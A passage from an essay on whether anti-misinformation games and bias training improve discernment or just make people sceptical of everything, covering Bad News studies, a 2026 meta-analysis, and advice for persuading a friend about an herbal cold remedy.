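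Researchers who teach people to spot false news have met the same problem. Players of the online game *Bad News* use the techniques of misinformation themselves to learn how it deceives people. Early trials found that people who had played it trusted false posts less. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, pointed out that players might have become either better at telling true from false or readier to call everything false.

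To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a woman judges 100 true stories and 100 false ones before and after playing such a game.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True stories she believes | 80 | 60 |
| False stories she believes | 40 | 20 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 140 | 140 |

The game has not made the player any better at telling true stories from false ones, but a researcher who asked only about the false stories would report that it had halved her mistakes. She would do worse in daily life if most of the stories she meets are true. Out of 900 true stories and 100 false ones, she would have judged 780 correctly before the game, but only 620 afterwards.

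Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, and found that the games reduced belief in both true and false items when the two sets were comparable. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reported the same result from four new experiments with 353 Canadian students. The game reduced belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51.

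But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. In their analysis, both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to develop *Bad News*, so independent confirmation would be useful. Still, their much broader evidence counts against the idea that such training inevitably makes people distrust everything.

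Short messages can have the same side effect. In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts that corrected false claims, gave tips on judging the news or discussed the spread of misinformation. Several posts made Americans and Poles less inclined to believe true claims as well as false ones. Tips on spotting partisan bias in the news made people in both countries slightly more doubtful of true claims without clearly reducing their belief in false ones. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all the effects had disappeared a week later.

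These tips concerned biased reporting, not the reader's own biases, but a lesson about cognitive bias could go wrong in a similar way. If the man learns only that people see causes where there are none, he has as much reason to doubt his asthma inhaler as his herb. He also needs to learn to tell a treatment that works from one that doesn't. The Spanish students practised this with both kinds of drug.

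### Willing trainees and reluctant opponents

Nearly everyone in these trials was a student, and most had agreed to the training or had it as part of a school day. The business students signed up for training that their school said could improve their decisions as managers, and nobody had told them that they were wrong about anything. The man with the remedy, however, would hear about bias from someone who had just disagreed with him, and he could reasonably suspect that the lesson was a way of winning the argument. Howell and colleagues similarly found more defensiveness among people who had not chosen to be tested for bias.

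The trials also mostly asked people to judge something new. The business students had no opinion about the racing team until they read the case, and the Spanish students had never heard of the drug. Training that stops people from forming a false belief may do little to change one they have held for years. Lord, Lepper and Preston's students did have firm opinions, so their experiment is the best evidence that a debiasing method can work on committed people. But those students were following a researcher's instructions, not a suggestion from someone who disagreed with them.

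In *Rewiring decision-making* (2024), Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti report that Daniel Kahneman, a founder of research on cognitive bias, thought in 2018 that people forget the rules of good reasoning in the heat of an argument. The trial in Paris didn't test this, because the students solved the case alone and in writing.

Training could even make arguments worse if people used it only to find fault with their opponents, as Yudkowsky feared. The Paris trial is somewhat reassuring, because trained students had a smaller bias blind spot than untrained ones (d = 0.50). However, this result comes from a questionnaire, and nobody observed the students arguing.

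The friend can't put the man through a course, but he can use methods from the ones that worked. He could ask, "If the trial had found that the herb worked, would you have noticed the same faults in it?" Or he could suggest an experiment. At the start of each cold, the man would toss a coin to decide whether to take the remedy, then write down how long the cold lasted. This would take a long time at four colds a year, but he would finally learn how long his colds last without the remedy.
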